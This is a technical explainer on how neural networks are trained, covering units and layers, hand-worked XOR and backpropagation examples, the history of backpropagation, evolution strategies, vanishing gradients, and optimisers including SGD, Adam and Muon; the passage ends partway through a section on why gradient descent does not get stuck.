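# Deep learning: how neural networks learn from data and reward, and why the result is hard to understand

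## What a neural network is and how learning differs from programming

Deep learning is a way of building computer systems out of neural networks, which are mathematical functions made of many simple units arranged in layers. People choose the general form of the function. A training procedure then sets the numbers inside it, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs score well on some measure. Image recognition, machine translation and the large language models behind today's chatbots all use this method.

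Artificial intelligence covers any attempt to make machines do things that seem to need intelligence, including programs that follow rules a person wrote. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a system's behaviour comes from fitting data. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with several layers, though researchers have never agreed on exactly how many layers make a network deep.

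Ordinary programming works when somebody can state the rule. A programmer writing tax software knows the thresholds and rates, types them in, and can later point to the line that produced any given bill. But it is hard to see how to start writing a program that recognises cats in photographs. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains that the code would have to pick out whatever countless cats have in common, against any background and from any camera angle. A neural network instead learns to recognise cats by training on millions or billions of example images.

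The usual notation for this is f(x; θ), where x is the input (say, the brightness of every pixel), θ is the full list of weights, and f is the form that people chose. The same code might label cats with one setting of θ, and label tumours or produce noise with another. Programmers write the code that multiplies numbers and adjusts weights, but nothing in it is specific to cats or tumours. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* says the advantage is that the designer only has to find the right general family of functions, rather than precisely the right function.

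### Units, layers and depth

A unit takes in a list of numbers and puts out one number. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. The example's activation function is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It turns 0.87 into 0.70. A simpler and very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts biases the same way it adjusts weights, and the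 word "weights" usually covers both.

A layer is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next, and nothing loops back. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Depth is the number of layers, by convention not counting the input, and width is the number of units in a layer. The word "neural" comes from a simplified model of the nerve cell from 1943, but Jurafsky and Martin note that modern practice no longer draws on the biology.

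### Exclusive-or, worked by hand

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit can compute even this simple function.

A single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise, cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so b cannot be positive. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be positive. But that is the total for (1, 1), which must give 0. Geometrically, a single unit divides the plane with one straight line, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

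Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution, which they take from an earlier textbook, with two hidden units and one output unit, all of them ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This works because, as the hidden columns show, the hidden layer maps both inputs that need the answer 1 to the same point, h = (1, 0), and a straight line can now separate that point from the other two. The pair (h₁, h₂) is a representation of the input, meaning that it redescribes the input as activations that make the remaining step easy.

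This depends on the ReLU. Without it in the hidden layer, h₁ − 2h₂ becomes (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x₁ − x₂. That is a single unit's weighted sum, and over the four rows it gives 2, 1, 1, 0, so no threshold can separate the middle two from the others. Layers of any size combine in the same way. If one layer computes W₁x + b₁ and the next computes W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, together they compute (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is one layer with different weights. Repeating this step reduces any number of layers without a nonlinear activation function to a single layer.

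A single unit can also get every row right if it receives the product x₁x₂ as a third input, because it can then compute x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Much of machine learning before deep learning worked this way. People who knew the subject designed the features, the properties of the input that the system would receive, and a simple method such as logistic regression (in effect one layer with a sigmoid) learned only how much weight to put on each. A deep network also learns the layers that produce the features.

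A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. The required width may be impractical, however. Yang (2025) also points out in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* that one hidden layer is enough to represent the approximation, but training may not find it. Jurafsky and Martin therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that such a network can "learn any function". In practice, adding depth usually works better than adding width, because lower layers can supply features that simplify the upper layers' task.

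### Weights that nobody wrote

In the exclusive-or network a person picked the weights, so it is still programming of a sort. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* has a useful comparison, in which the same small network gets its weights once by hand and once by training. The task is "if x then y else z": copy y when x is 1, and copy z when x is 0. The version by hand is easy to read:

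h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(z − x)
output = sigmoid(10h₁ + 10h₂ − 5)

One hidden unit is on when x and y are both 1, the other is on when z is 1 and x is 0, and the output is close to 1 if either is on. Training began instead from random weights and made 10,000 passes through the eight possible inputs. It arrived at this:

h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
h₂ = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
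output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

This is also correct, with an error of at most 1%. The output starts high because of the 4.95. The first hidden unit pulls it down unless x is 0 and z is 1, and the second pushes it back up when x and y are both 1. So the trained network uses roughly the two conditions a person would use, with one of them inverted. Another training run can end with quite different numbers, and according to the chapter, weights as tidy as the first set do not arise in practice.

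The same chapter then describes a network for recognizing handwritten digits, with 784 inputs (one per pixel), 512 hidden units and 10 outputs (one per digit). It has 407,050 weights and biases. After five passes through 60,000 labelled images, it classified 97.0% of 10,000 new images correctly. No programmer wrote a description of what a 7 looks like, or could have set all the weights and biases by hand.

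### What goes into a training run

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe any deep learning system by four components, which the exclusive-or problem can illustrate. The architecture is the form f, here two hidden ReLUs feeding a third. The data are the four rows of the table. The objective is a number that measures how well the network does on the data, such as the average squared gap between its output and the right answer, and is called the loss when lower is better. The learning rule specifies how the weights start, usually at random, and how each step changes them, usually by a small move in the direction that reduces the loss. People choose all four components, and the final weights depend on those choices and partly on the random start. Researchers can record every weight and activation along the way, but the result is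 still hard to understand, which Simon and colleagues attribute to its complexity.

The objective has to compare the network's outputs with something. In supervised learning, it compares them with labels, which are right answers attached to each example, as with the digits. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data itself. For example, the network predicts the next word of a text, and its prediction is compared with the actual word. Because no one has to label anything, the training text can include a sizeable share of what people have ever put online. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an action or an answer and receives a reward, which is a score for what it did. For example, it might be scored on whether a program it wrote passed its tests. A modern language model is typically trained in all three ways.

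A neural network's weights change at every step of training. Developers normally freeze them afterwards, so the network uses the same weights for every question, and only its activations vary from one input to the next. A chatbot can use a name that its user gave ten minutes earlier because the earlier conversation is part of the current input, not because its weights have changed. If the company later trains on that conversation, the new training run produces a new set of weights.

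### Tokens and the transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give two reasons not to use only whole words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words. In any language, new words also keep appearing, and the number of distinct words grows slightly faster than the square root of the length of the text. Pieces solve this second problem because a model can combine them into words that never occurred in its training data. An algorithm such as byte-pair encoding chooses the pieces by repeatedly merging adjacent letters or pieces that often occur together.

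The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original 2017 design), and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, usually 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin. Each token's vector is called the residual stream as it moves through the stack, because each component of a block reads from it and adds its own output back in. One component, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it, giving more weight to those that match best. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" draws mostly on "chicken" and "road", since the word could still refer to either. The network computes these attention weights afresh for every input, so they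 are activations and not part of θ. The other main component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, is a two-layer network much like the exclusive-or one but far wider, and it works on each position separately. After the last block, a final step converts the vector into a probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that it comes next.

### A short history

Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron in 1957. It was a unit with a yes-or-no output and a rule for correcting its weights after each mistake, but the rule could train only one layer. In 1969, Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer networks had limits. Their proof did not apply to networks with more layers, but it still damaged the field because Rosenblatt's rule could not train those networks. American and British agencies cut their funding for the field.

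The field lacked a practical way to train hidden layers. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) popularized one called backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in the network contributes to the error. They reported that hidden units trained this way came to represent important features of the task, which earlier methods like Rosenblatt's could not achieve. Seppo Linnainmaa had already set out the algorithm's modern form in a 1970 master's thesis, and Paul Werbos had applied it to neural networks in 1982.

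Wide adoption took much longer. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet beat other image-recognition systems by a large margin, which drew money and researchers to the field. Better random starting weights and changes to the architecture then made much deeper networks trainable. The transformer appeared in 2017 and soon replaced older designs for language. The university lecture slides *neural networks* credit the next big jump, in coding and mathematics, to reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check. They cite the gold medal that Google's Gemini Deep Think won at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The models of late 2026 are well past that level.

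## Loss and backpropagation

Training must determine whether to raise or lower each weight in a network, and by how much. A large language model has billions of weights, and a wrong answer does not show which of them to change. To find out, deep learning uses backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.

### Squared error and the gradient

Squared error is the simplest loss to work with. For one example with outputs y₁ to yₘ and right answers t₁ to tₘ, half the squared error is

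L = ½[(y₁ − t₁)² + … + (yₘ − tₘ)²]

The loss on a whole set of data is the sum or average of this over all the examples. Squaring stops an output that is too high from cancelling one that is too low, and it makes an error twice as large add four times as much to the loss. The ½ is there for convenience, because it makes the slope of the loss with respect to an output equal to the error, y − t. Language models use a different loss, cross-entropy, but the method below works for it too.

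Once the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. The slope for one weight, written ∂L/∂wᵢ, is the change in the loss per unit of change in that weight, for a very small change, with all other weights held still:

∂L/∂wᵢ = limit, as h shrinks to 0, of [L(w₁, …, wᵢ + h, …, wₙ) − L(w₁, …, wₙ)] / h

The gradient is the list of these slopes, (∂L/∂w₁, …, ∂L/∂wₙ), one for each weight. A negative slope means that raising the weight a little would lower the loss. Training therefore subtracts from each weight its slope times a small number called the learning rate.

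### A backward pass by hand

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

h = ReLU(w₁x)
y = w₂h
L = ½(y − t)²

Let the input x be 1, the target t be 1, and the weights be w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.8. Running the network, called the forward pass, gives h = 0.5 and y = 0.4. The output is 0.6 too low, so the loss is ½ × 0.36 = 0.180.

The first weight affects the loss only by changing h, which changes y, which changes L. The chain rule of calculus says that the slopes along such a path multiply. If y moves 0.8 times as fast as h, and L moves −0.6 times as fast as y, then L moves −0.48 times as fast as h. Backpropagation applies this rule starting from the loss:

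∂L/∂y = y − t = −0.6
∂L/∂w₂ = ∂L/∂y × h = −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30
∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂y × w₂ = −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48
∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h × (slope of the ReLU) × x = −0.48 × 1 × 1 = −0.48

The gradients for both weights use the same −0.6, so backpropagation computes it only once. We can check the last line by raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51. The output becomes 0.408 and the loss becomes 0.17523, a fall of 0.477 per unit of weight. This differs slightly from 0.48 because the loss is curved and a change of 0.01 is not infinitely small.

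With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ becomes 0.5 + 0.048 = 0.548 and w₂ becomes 0.8 + 0.030 = 0.830. The new output is about 0.455 and the new loss about 0.149. Training consists of many steps like this one.

### The rule for any number of layers

In a larger network, a hidden unit usually feeds many others, so it affects the loss along many paths. The chain rule multiplies the slopes along each path and adds the products. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the function ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. Here x₂ affects the output through x₁x₂, with a slope of 2, and through −sin x₂, with a slope of −0.284, so its total slope is 1.716.

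For a network, let aᵢ be the activation of unit i, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j. Unit j computes the total zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ + bⱼ and then the activation aⱼ = g(zⱼ). Write δⱼ for ∂L/∂zⱼ, the slope of the loss with respect to that total, and g′ for the slope of the activation function. Three formulas then give the whole gradient:

output units: δⱼ = (aⱼ − tⱼ) × g′(zⱼ)
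hidden units: δᵢ = g′(zᵢ) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼδⱼ
weights and biases: ∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = aᵢδⱼ and ∂L/∂bⱼ = δⱼ

The hidden-unit formula holds because a small change in aᵢ changes each total zⱼ by wᵢⱼ times as much, and each zⱼ changes the loss at the rate δⱼ. The weight formula holds because changing wᵢⱼ changes zⱼ at the rate aᵢ. So the computer runs the network forward, storing every activation, then computes δ for the output layer and works backward one layer at a time, using each layer's δs to compute those of the layer before.

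Strictly, backpropagation is the name of this calculation, though people often use the word for the whole of training. Training starts from random weights because the formulas give identical slopes to two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights, so every step would keep them identical. Rumelhart and colleagues started from small random weights to break that symmetry.

### What the backward pass saves

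A simpler way to get the gradient is to nudge each weight in turn, run the network again and see how the loss changes, but this takes one run per weight. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) points out that a model with a million weights would need a million forward passes. With a billion weights, a computer doing a thousand runs a second would take about eleven and a half days for a single training step.

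A backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two forward passes, however many weights there are. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group, counted the operations layer by layer. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its weights by the incoming activations. In the backward pass, it does two multiplications of that size, one to get the slopes for its own weights and one to pass slopes down to the layer below. The first layer can skip the second multiplication because training does not change the input. For a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer, such as the digit recognizer described earlier, the backward pass therefore takes only a little more computation than the forward pass. The ratio of backward to forward computation can reach three to one when each training step uses very few examples, because updating the weights then takes up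 a noticeable share of the work.

This saving also applies outside neural networks. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls it the "cheap gradient principle": computing a function's gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, and that constant does not depend on the number of parameters. Baydin and colleagues put the constant below 6, and typically at 2 to 3. They also timed both methods on a formula from thermodynamics. With 50 variables, nudging took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the formula once, while the backward method took 1.96 times as long. With a single variable, nudging was slightly faster.

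Backpropagation saves computation by applying the chain rule backwards, from the loss towards the weights. The chain rule also works forwards, but that takes one pass per weight. Going backwards takes one pass per output, and the loss is a single number, so one pass covers every weight. This requires more memory, because the computer has to store the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them. Engineers can reduce the memory needed by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest.

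### Who invented it

The origins of backpropagation are disputed, partly because people disagree about what counts as inventing it. Baydin and colleagues trace the essential idea to the control theory of the 1950s and 1960s, which dealt with problems such as steering a system along the best path. Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis has the best claim to the algorithm itself, though the essay *backstory of backpropagation* concludes that he has "priority but no paternity". The thesis was in Finnish and, as the online post *Who invented backpropagation?* notes, did not mention neural networks.

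Werbos dates his version to 1971. His 1974 thesis discussed neural networks briefly, but according to the essay, he did not manage to publish the method until around 1982. David Parker and Yann Le Cun independently found variants in the mid-1980s, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged in their 1986 paper.

The dispute over who invented backpropagation resurfaced when Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize. According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber attacked the prize for crediting Hinton with the invention. Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation."

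### Searching without a backward pass

Backpropagation is not the only way to train a network. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s and 1970s, try random changes to all the weights at once and need only forward passes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models this way. At each step they made N = 30 copies of the model, added a different random vector εᵢ (scaled to be small) to the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. The update was

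θ ← θ + (α/N) Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the learning rate and Zᵢ is copy i's score, less the average score and divided by the standard deviation. The sum leans towards the random changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

Surprisingly, this works with only 30 copies. *Hyper-ES* (2026) stresses that in a space of billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any useful one. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) split the update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. In their simplest model, the first has an expected length of α and the second has a typical length of α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the useless part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful one.

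Even so, the model improved, including at steps where all 30 copies did worse than the original. Dailey and colleagues explain that the big random changes hurt every copy by roughly the same amount, so the differences between the copies' scores still carry information about the gradient. Averaging then shrinks the useless part of the changes and preserves the rest. At their settings, the final step is only about an eleventh as long as each random change, so it causes much less of this general damage.

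Researchers disagree about how well evolution strategies compare with gradient methods. Qiu and colleagues tested them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Evolution strategies raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 31.2% to 66.8% correct, while GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses backpropagation, reached at most 54.2%. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues ran the same evolutionary code on two smaller models and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons. For the one-billion-weight Llama model on Countdown, the two groups report similar scores for evolution strategies (16.8% and 15.2%) but very different scores for GRPO (at most 14.5% in the first study and 37.6% in the second). So for that model, at least, the dispute is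 mainly about how well each group ran GRPO.

Abdi and colleagues also found that as they kept training a Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on an older test of common sense fell by about 10%, while with GRPO it held steady. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did. This fits the arithmetic above, in which nearly all of each step is sideways movement.

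Training from random weights is harder than fine-tuning. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per step. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation and the plainest form of gradient descent, but used about 180 times as many hours of computing. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers have explored gradient-free training too little to dismiss it, and suggest searching in far fewer dimensions. They acknowledge that from-scratch training of this kind has mostly been limited to small networks. *An Educated Guess* (2026), which proposes an alternative to backpropagation, still calls it "the workhorse of modern deep learning".

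### When the slope is zero

Backpropagation needs informative slopes, and some functions don't have them. Suppose the hidden unit in the worked example output 1 for any positive total and 0 otherwise. It would output 1 with w₁ at 0.5, and also at 0.49 or 0.51. The slope for w₁ would therefore be zero, even though a large enough change to w₁ would switch the unit off. A step function has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope, so a hidden layer of such units blocks the backward pass. Rosenblatt's perceptron was a unit of this kind.

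Evolution strategies can get past a step because some of the random changes are large enough to cross it. Sarkar and colleagues relied on this to train a language model that used only whole numbers throughout, which leaves no smooth slopes to compute.

The number of mistakes a classifier makes is a step function of its weights. A tiny change to one weight almost never changes which label scores highest, so the slope is nearly always zero. People therefore train classifiers on a smoother measure, such as squared error or cross-entropy, even if they care about the number of mistakes.

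ReLUs have a milder form of the problem. Their slope is 1 for positive totals and 0 for negative ones. If w₁ in the worked example were −0.5, the hidden unit would put out 0, and so would the network. The loss would be 0.5, worse than before, but the slope for w₂ would be zero because h is 0, and the slope for w₁ would be zero because the ReLU is flat there. Further training steps would change neither weight. In a real network, a unit can be off for some examples and still learn from others. It stops learning for good only if it is off for every example in the data and stays off, which can happen after a single step that is too large. A common remedy is the leaky ReLU, which gives negative totals a small slope, such as 0.01, so that the unit can still learn from them.

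### Slopes that vanish or explode with depth

In a deep network, the slope for an early weight can become very small or very large even when no single slope along the way is zero. With one unit per layer, the slope for the first weight includes a factor wₖg′(zₖ) for every later layer k. Over 50 layers, factors of 0.9 shrink the slope to half a percent of its size, while factors of 1.1 multiply it by 117. The sigmoid is especially likely to shrink it, because the sigmoid's own slope is never more than 0.25. Ten sigmoid layers with weights of 1 reduce the slope to less than a millionth of its size.

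When gradients vanish, the early layers hardly change from their random initial weights, and the later layers have to use the output of those weights. A single step can move the weights to useless values if gradients explode. Choosing the initial weights carefully helps because each layer then typically multiplies the gradient by a factor near 1, but training changes the weights, so the factor may not stay there.

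Residual connections change the factors themselves. Instead of replacing its input a with F(a), a layer adds to it and passes on a + F(a). If F has slope f, the layer's slope is now 1 + f. For two layers in a row, the product is

(1 + f₁)(1 + f₂) = 1 + f₁ + f₂ + f₁f₂

Without the residual connections, only the last term would remain, and it is tiny when f₁ and f₂ are small. The 1 passes the slope at the top directly to the bottom, unchanged. A transformer's residual stream repeats this arrangement through the whole stack.

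Slopes can still grow with residual connections, since 50 layers with f = 0.1 multiply the slope by 117. Normalisation helps limit this growth. Layer normalisation, the common version in transformers, subtracts the average from a vector of activations, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a trainable scale and shift. Before that last step, the activations 2, 4, 6 and the activations 200, 400, 600 both become −1.22, 0, 1.22. This keeps activations from growing from layer to layer. It also counteracts large weights, because doubling all the weights that feed a normalised layer leaves its output the same and halves their slopes.

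### The loss, the aim and the behaviour

The loss, the designers' aim and the network's behaviour are different things, though they are easy to confuse. In the worked example, the only training data are the input 1 and the target 1. Suppose the designers want the absolute value of x. Training can bring the loss to zero, for instance with w₁ = w₂ = 1. The trained network then gives 2 for an input of 2, as intended, but for −2 the ReLU is off and the output is 0 instead of 2. The loss is still zero because it measures error only on the training data, while the designers' aim covers every number and the weights determine what the network outputs.

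More data would expose this particular failure, but a loss can also differ from the aim on the training data itself. Suppose a classifier choosing between two labels gives the right label a probability of 0.51 on each of two images, so it classifies both correctly. Training then moves the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.49. Half the summed squared error on the right labels falls from 0.24 to 0.13, but the number of mistakes rises from zero to one. A low loss also does not show that the network has the goal of lowering it, because the training procedure lowers the loss and the network only turns inputs into outputs.

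The gradient measures only how sensitive the loss is to small changes in each weight, so describing it as assigning blame for an error, as people often do, overstates what it shows. In the worked example, w₁ has a steeper slope than w₂ because w₂ is the larger number and multiplies w₁. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 both slopes are zero, yet setting either weight to zero would reduce the output to zero. The slopes also hold only near the current weights. A learning rate of 5 instead of 0.1 would have moved the output from 0.4 to 6.67 and the loss from 0.18 to about 16.

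This process can produce good solutions without any step containing the idea behind them. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, each hidden unit had weights that were equal and opposite on the two sides, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gives each of the eight possible half-rows a different sum, so only symmetrical rows cancel. A person might choose those weights for that reason, but the training procedure reached them using only the slope of the error with respect to each weight.

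## Gradient descent

Because the slopes from backpropagation hold only near the current weights, gradient descent takes a small step, computes them again from the new position, and repeats this, often hundreds of thousands of times. In its plainest form the rule is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η is the learning rate.

### How large a step can be

A slope gives the direction of a step but not how far it can safely go. That depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. The simplest case is a single weight with the loss L = ½λθ². The minimum is at θ = 0, the slope is λθ, and the curvature is λ everywhere. One step gives

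θ ← θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

so every step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. The weight approaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that λ must be below 2/η.

With η = 0.1, the limit on the curvature λ is 20. At λ = 10 the factor is 0, and a single step lands on the minimum. At λ = 25 the factor is −1.5, so a weight that starts at 1 goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375. Each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. When the curvature is low, the weight converges, but slowly. At λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.99, and the weight needs 69 steps to get halfway to the minimum.

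The loss of a real network has very different curvatures in different directions, so its gradient is badly scaled for plain gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for all of them. The most sharply curved direction limits that rate, and training is then slow along the flat ones.

### Mini-batches and momentum

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every step would be far too expensive. Mini-batch gradient descent, better known as stochastic gradient descent or SGD, uses a random sample of B examples instead:

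θ ← θ − ηg, where g = (1/B) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

On average g equals the full gradient, but any single g is off by a random amount whose typical size falls as 1/√B, so using four times as many examples only halves the error. Batches for language models can still be very large. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA used a standard batch of 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 25 million tokens.

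SGD doesn't correct bad scaling, and its noise keeps it from settling. In the one-weight example, θ keeps jittering around 0, and the extra loss from the jitter is roughly proportional to η. This is one reason developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Three large open models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all finished at a tenth of their peak learning rate, according to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026). Runs also usually start with a warmup, in which the learning rate climbs to its peak.

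Momentum adds a running total of past gradients, v:

v ← βv + g
θ ← θ − ηv

With β = 0.9, steps along a constant slope grow to ten times their size without momentum, while steps along a slope that flips sign each time shrink to about half. Noise partly cancels, so it grows only about 2.3 times. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) works through the one-weight loss with momentum, and its recursion implies that training is stable only when λ is below 2(1 + β)/η. With η = 0.1 that limit is 38, so the λ = 25 case now converges. In the flat direction with λ = 0.1, the distance to the minimum eventually halves about every 13 steps instead of every 69. Momentum only eases the scaling problem, though, because all directions still share one learning rate.

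### Adam

Adam gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m, and another of the gradient's square, s:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√ŝ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 100 and another has a steady gradient of 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η. If a weight's gradient instead averages 0.1 with noise of typical size 1, m is around 0.1 and √s is around 1, so the average step is only a tenth of η. Adam thus takes smaller steps when the gradient is mostly noise than when it is consistent.

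Its weakness is that it rescales each weight separately. Lavie and colleagues explain that this cannot fully correct for a steep direction that runs diagonally, through a combination of weights.

AdamW, for years the standard choice for language models, also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This weight decay helps keep training stable, but it shifts where the weights settle. For a loss of ½a(w − c)², a constant decay d makes the weight settle at ac/(a + d) instead of at the minimum, c. Apte proposes making the decay fade as the learning rate falls. In a test, a 932-million-weight model trained this way reached the same loss on held-out text in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

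### What Muon changes

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices, and the Muon optimiser updates each matrix as a whole. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others, and the amounts of stretch are its singular values. Muon takes the momentum for a weight matrix, written UΣVᵀ with the singular values in Σ, and replaces it with UVᵀ, which sets all the nonzero singular values to 1.

Suppose the momentum matrix has rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). It multiplies the vector (1, 1) by 5 and the vector (1, −1) by 1. If the gradients are steady, Adam turns every entry into 1, which gives a matrix that multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the update loses the weaker direction. Muon produces the identity matrix, which multiplies both vectors by 1.

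Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a short sequence of matrix multiplications that changes each singular value σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. With the simple choice a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Practical versions use coefficients that need fewer repetitions.

This corrects bad scaling within a matrix much more thoroughly than Adam does, but it can also enlarge a weak direction that is mostly noise, even though the momentum first averages some of the noise away. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, blame the equalising of singular values for sudden spikes in the loss and for weights that keep growing. Their alternative reduces only the singular values above a threshold.

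Muon spread quickly. Apte reports that it is the main optimiser for the open frontier mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token) released since 2025 with published training recipes. AdamW typically still trains a minority of the weights, such as embeddings and normalisation scales. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives faster convergence and more stable training as the reasons for using Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes that model's successor, applies Muon separately to each attention head's part of the query and key matrices, and reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also benefited from this. Muon also needs somewhat less memory, because it stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two. In a test by PyTorch, this cut peak memory per processor by 9%.

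How much better Muon trains models is less certain. Khona and colleagues trained a model with 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active for any one token, and got a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, even at twice the batch size. The Muon model scored higher on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). Only the Muon run built up its batch size gradually, so the optimiser may not account for the whole difference. The online notes *Muon* cite a 2025 comparison by Wen and colleagues that tuned both methods carefully. Muon was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models of up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. There is also no agreed explanation for the gain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism unclear before proposing one in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*.

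### Why descent does not get stuck

All these rules use only information about the loss near the current weights. This is enough on a convex, bowl-shaped loss, because descent cannot get stuck above the minimum. But the loss of a deep network can have many minima at different heights, and classical theory gives good reason to expect that descent would stop in a poor one.

The large number of good solutions helps gradient descent find one. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged, so a layer of 512 units gives 512 × 511 × … × 1 equivalent versions of any solution. Solutions can also form continuous curves. For example, the network from the worked example of backpropagation, with y = w₂ReLU(w₁x), x = 1 and a target of 1, has zero loss wherever w₁ is positive and w₁w₂ = 1.

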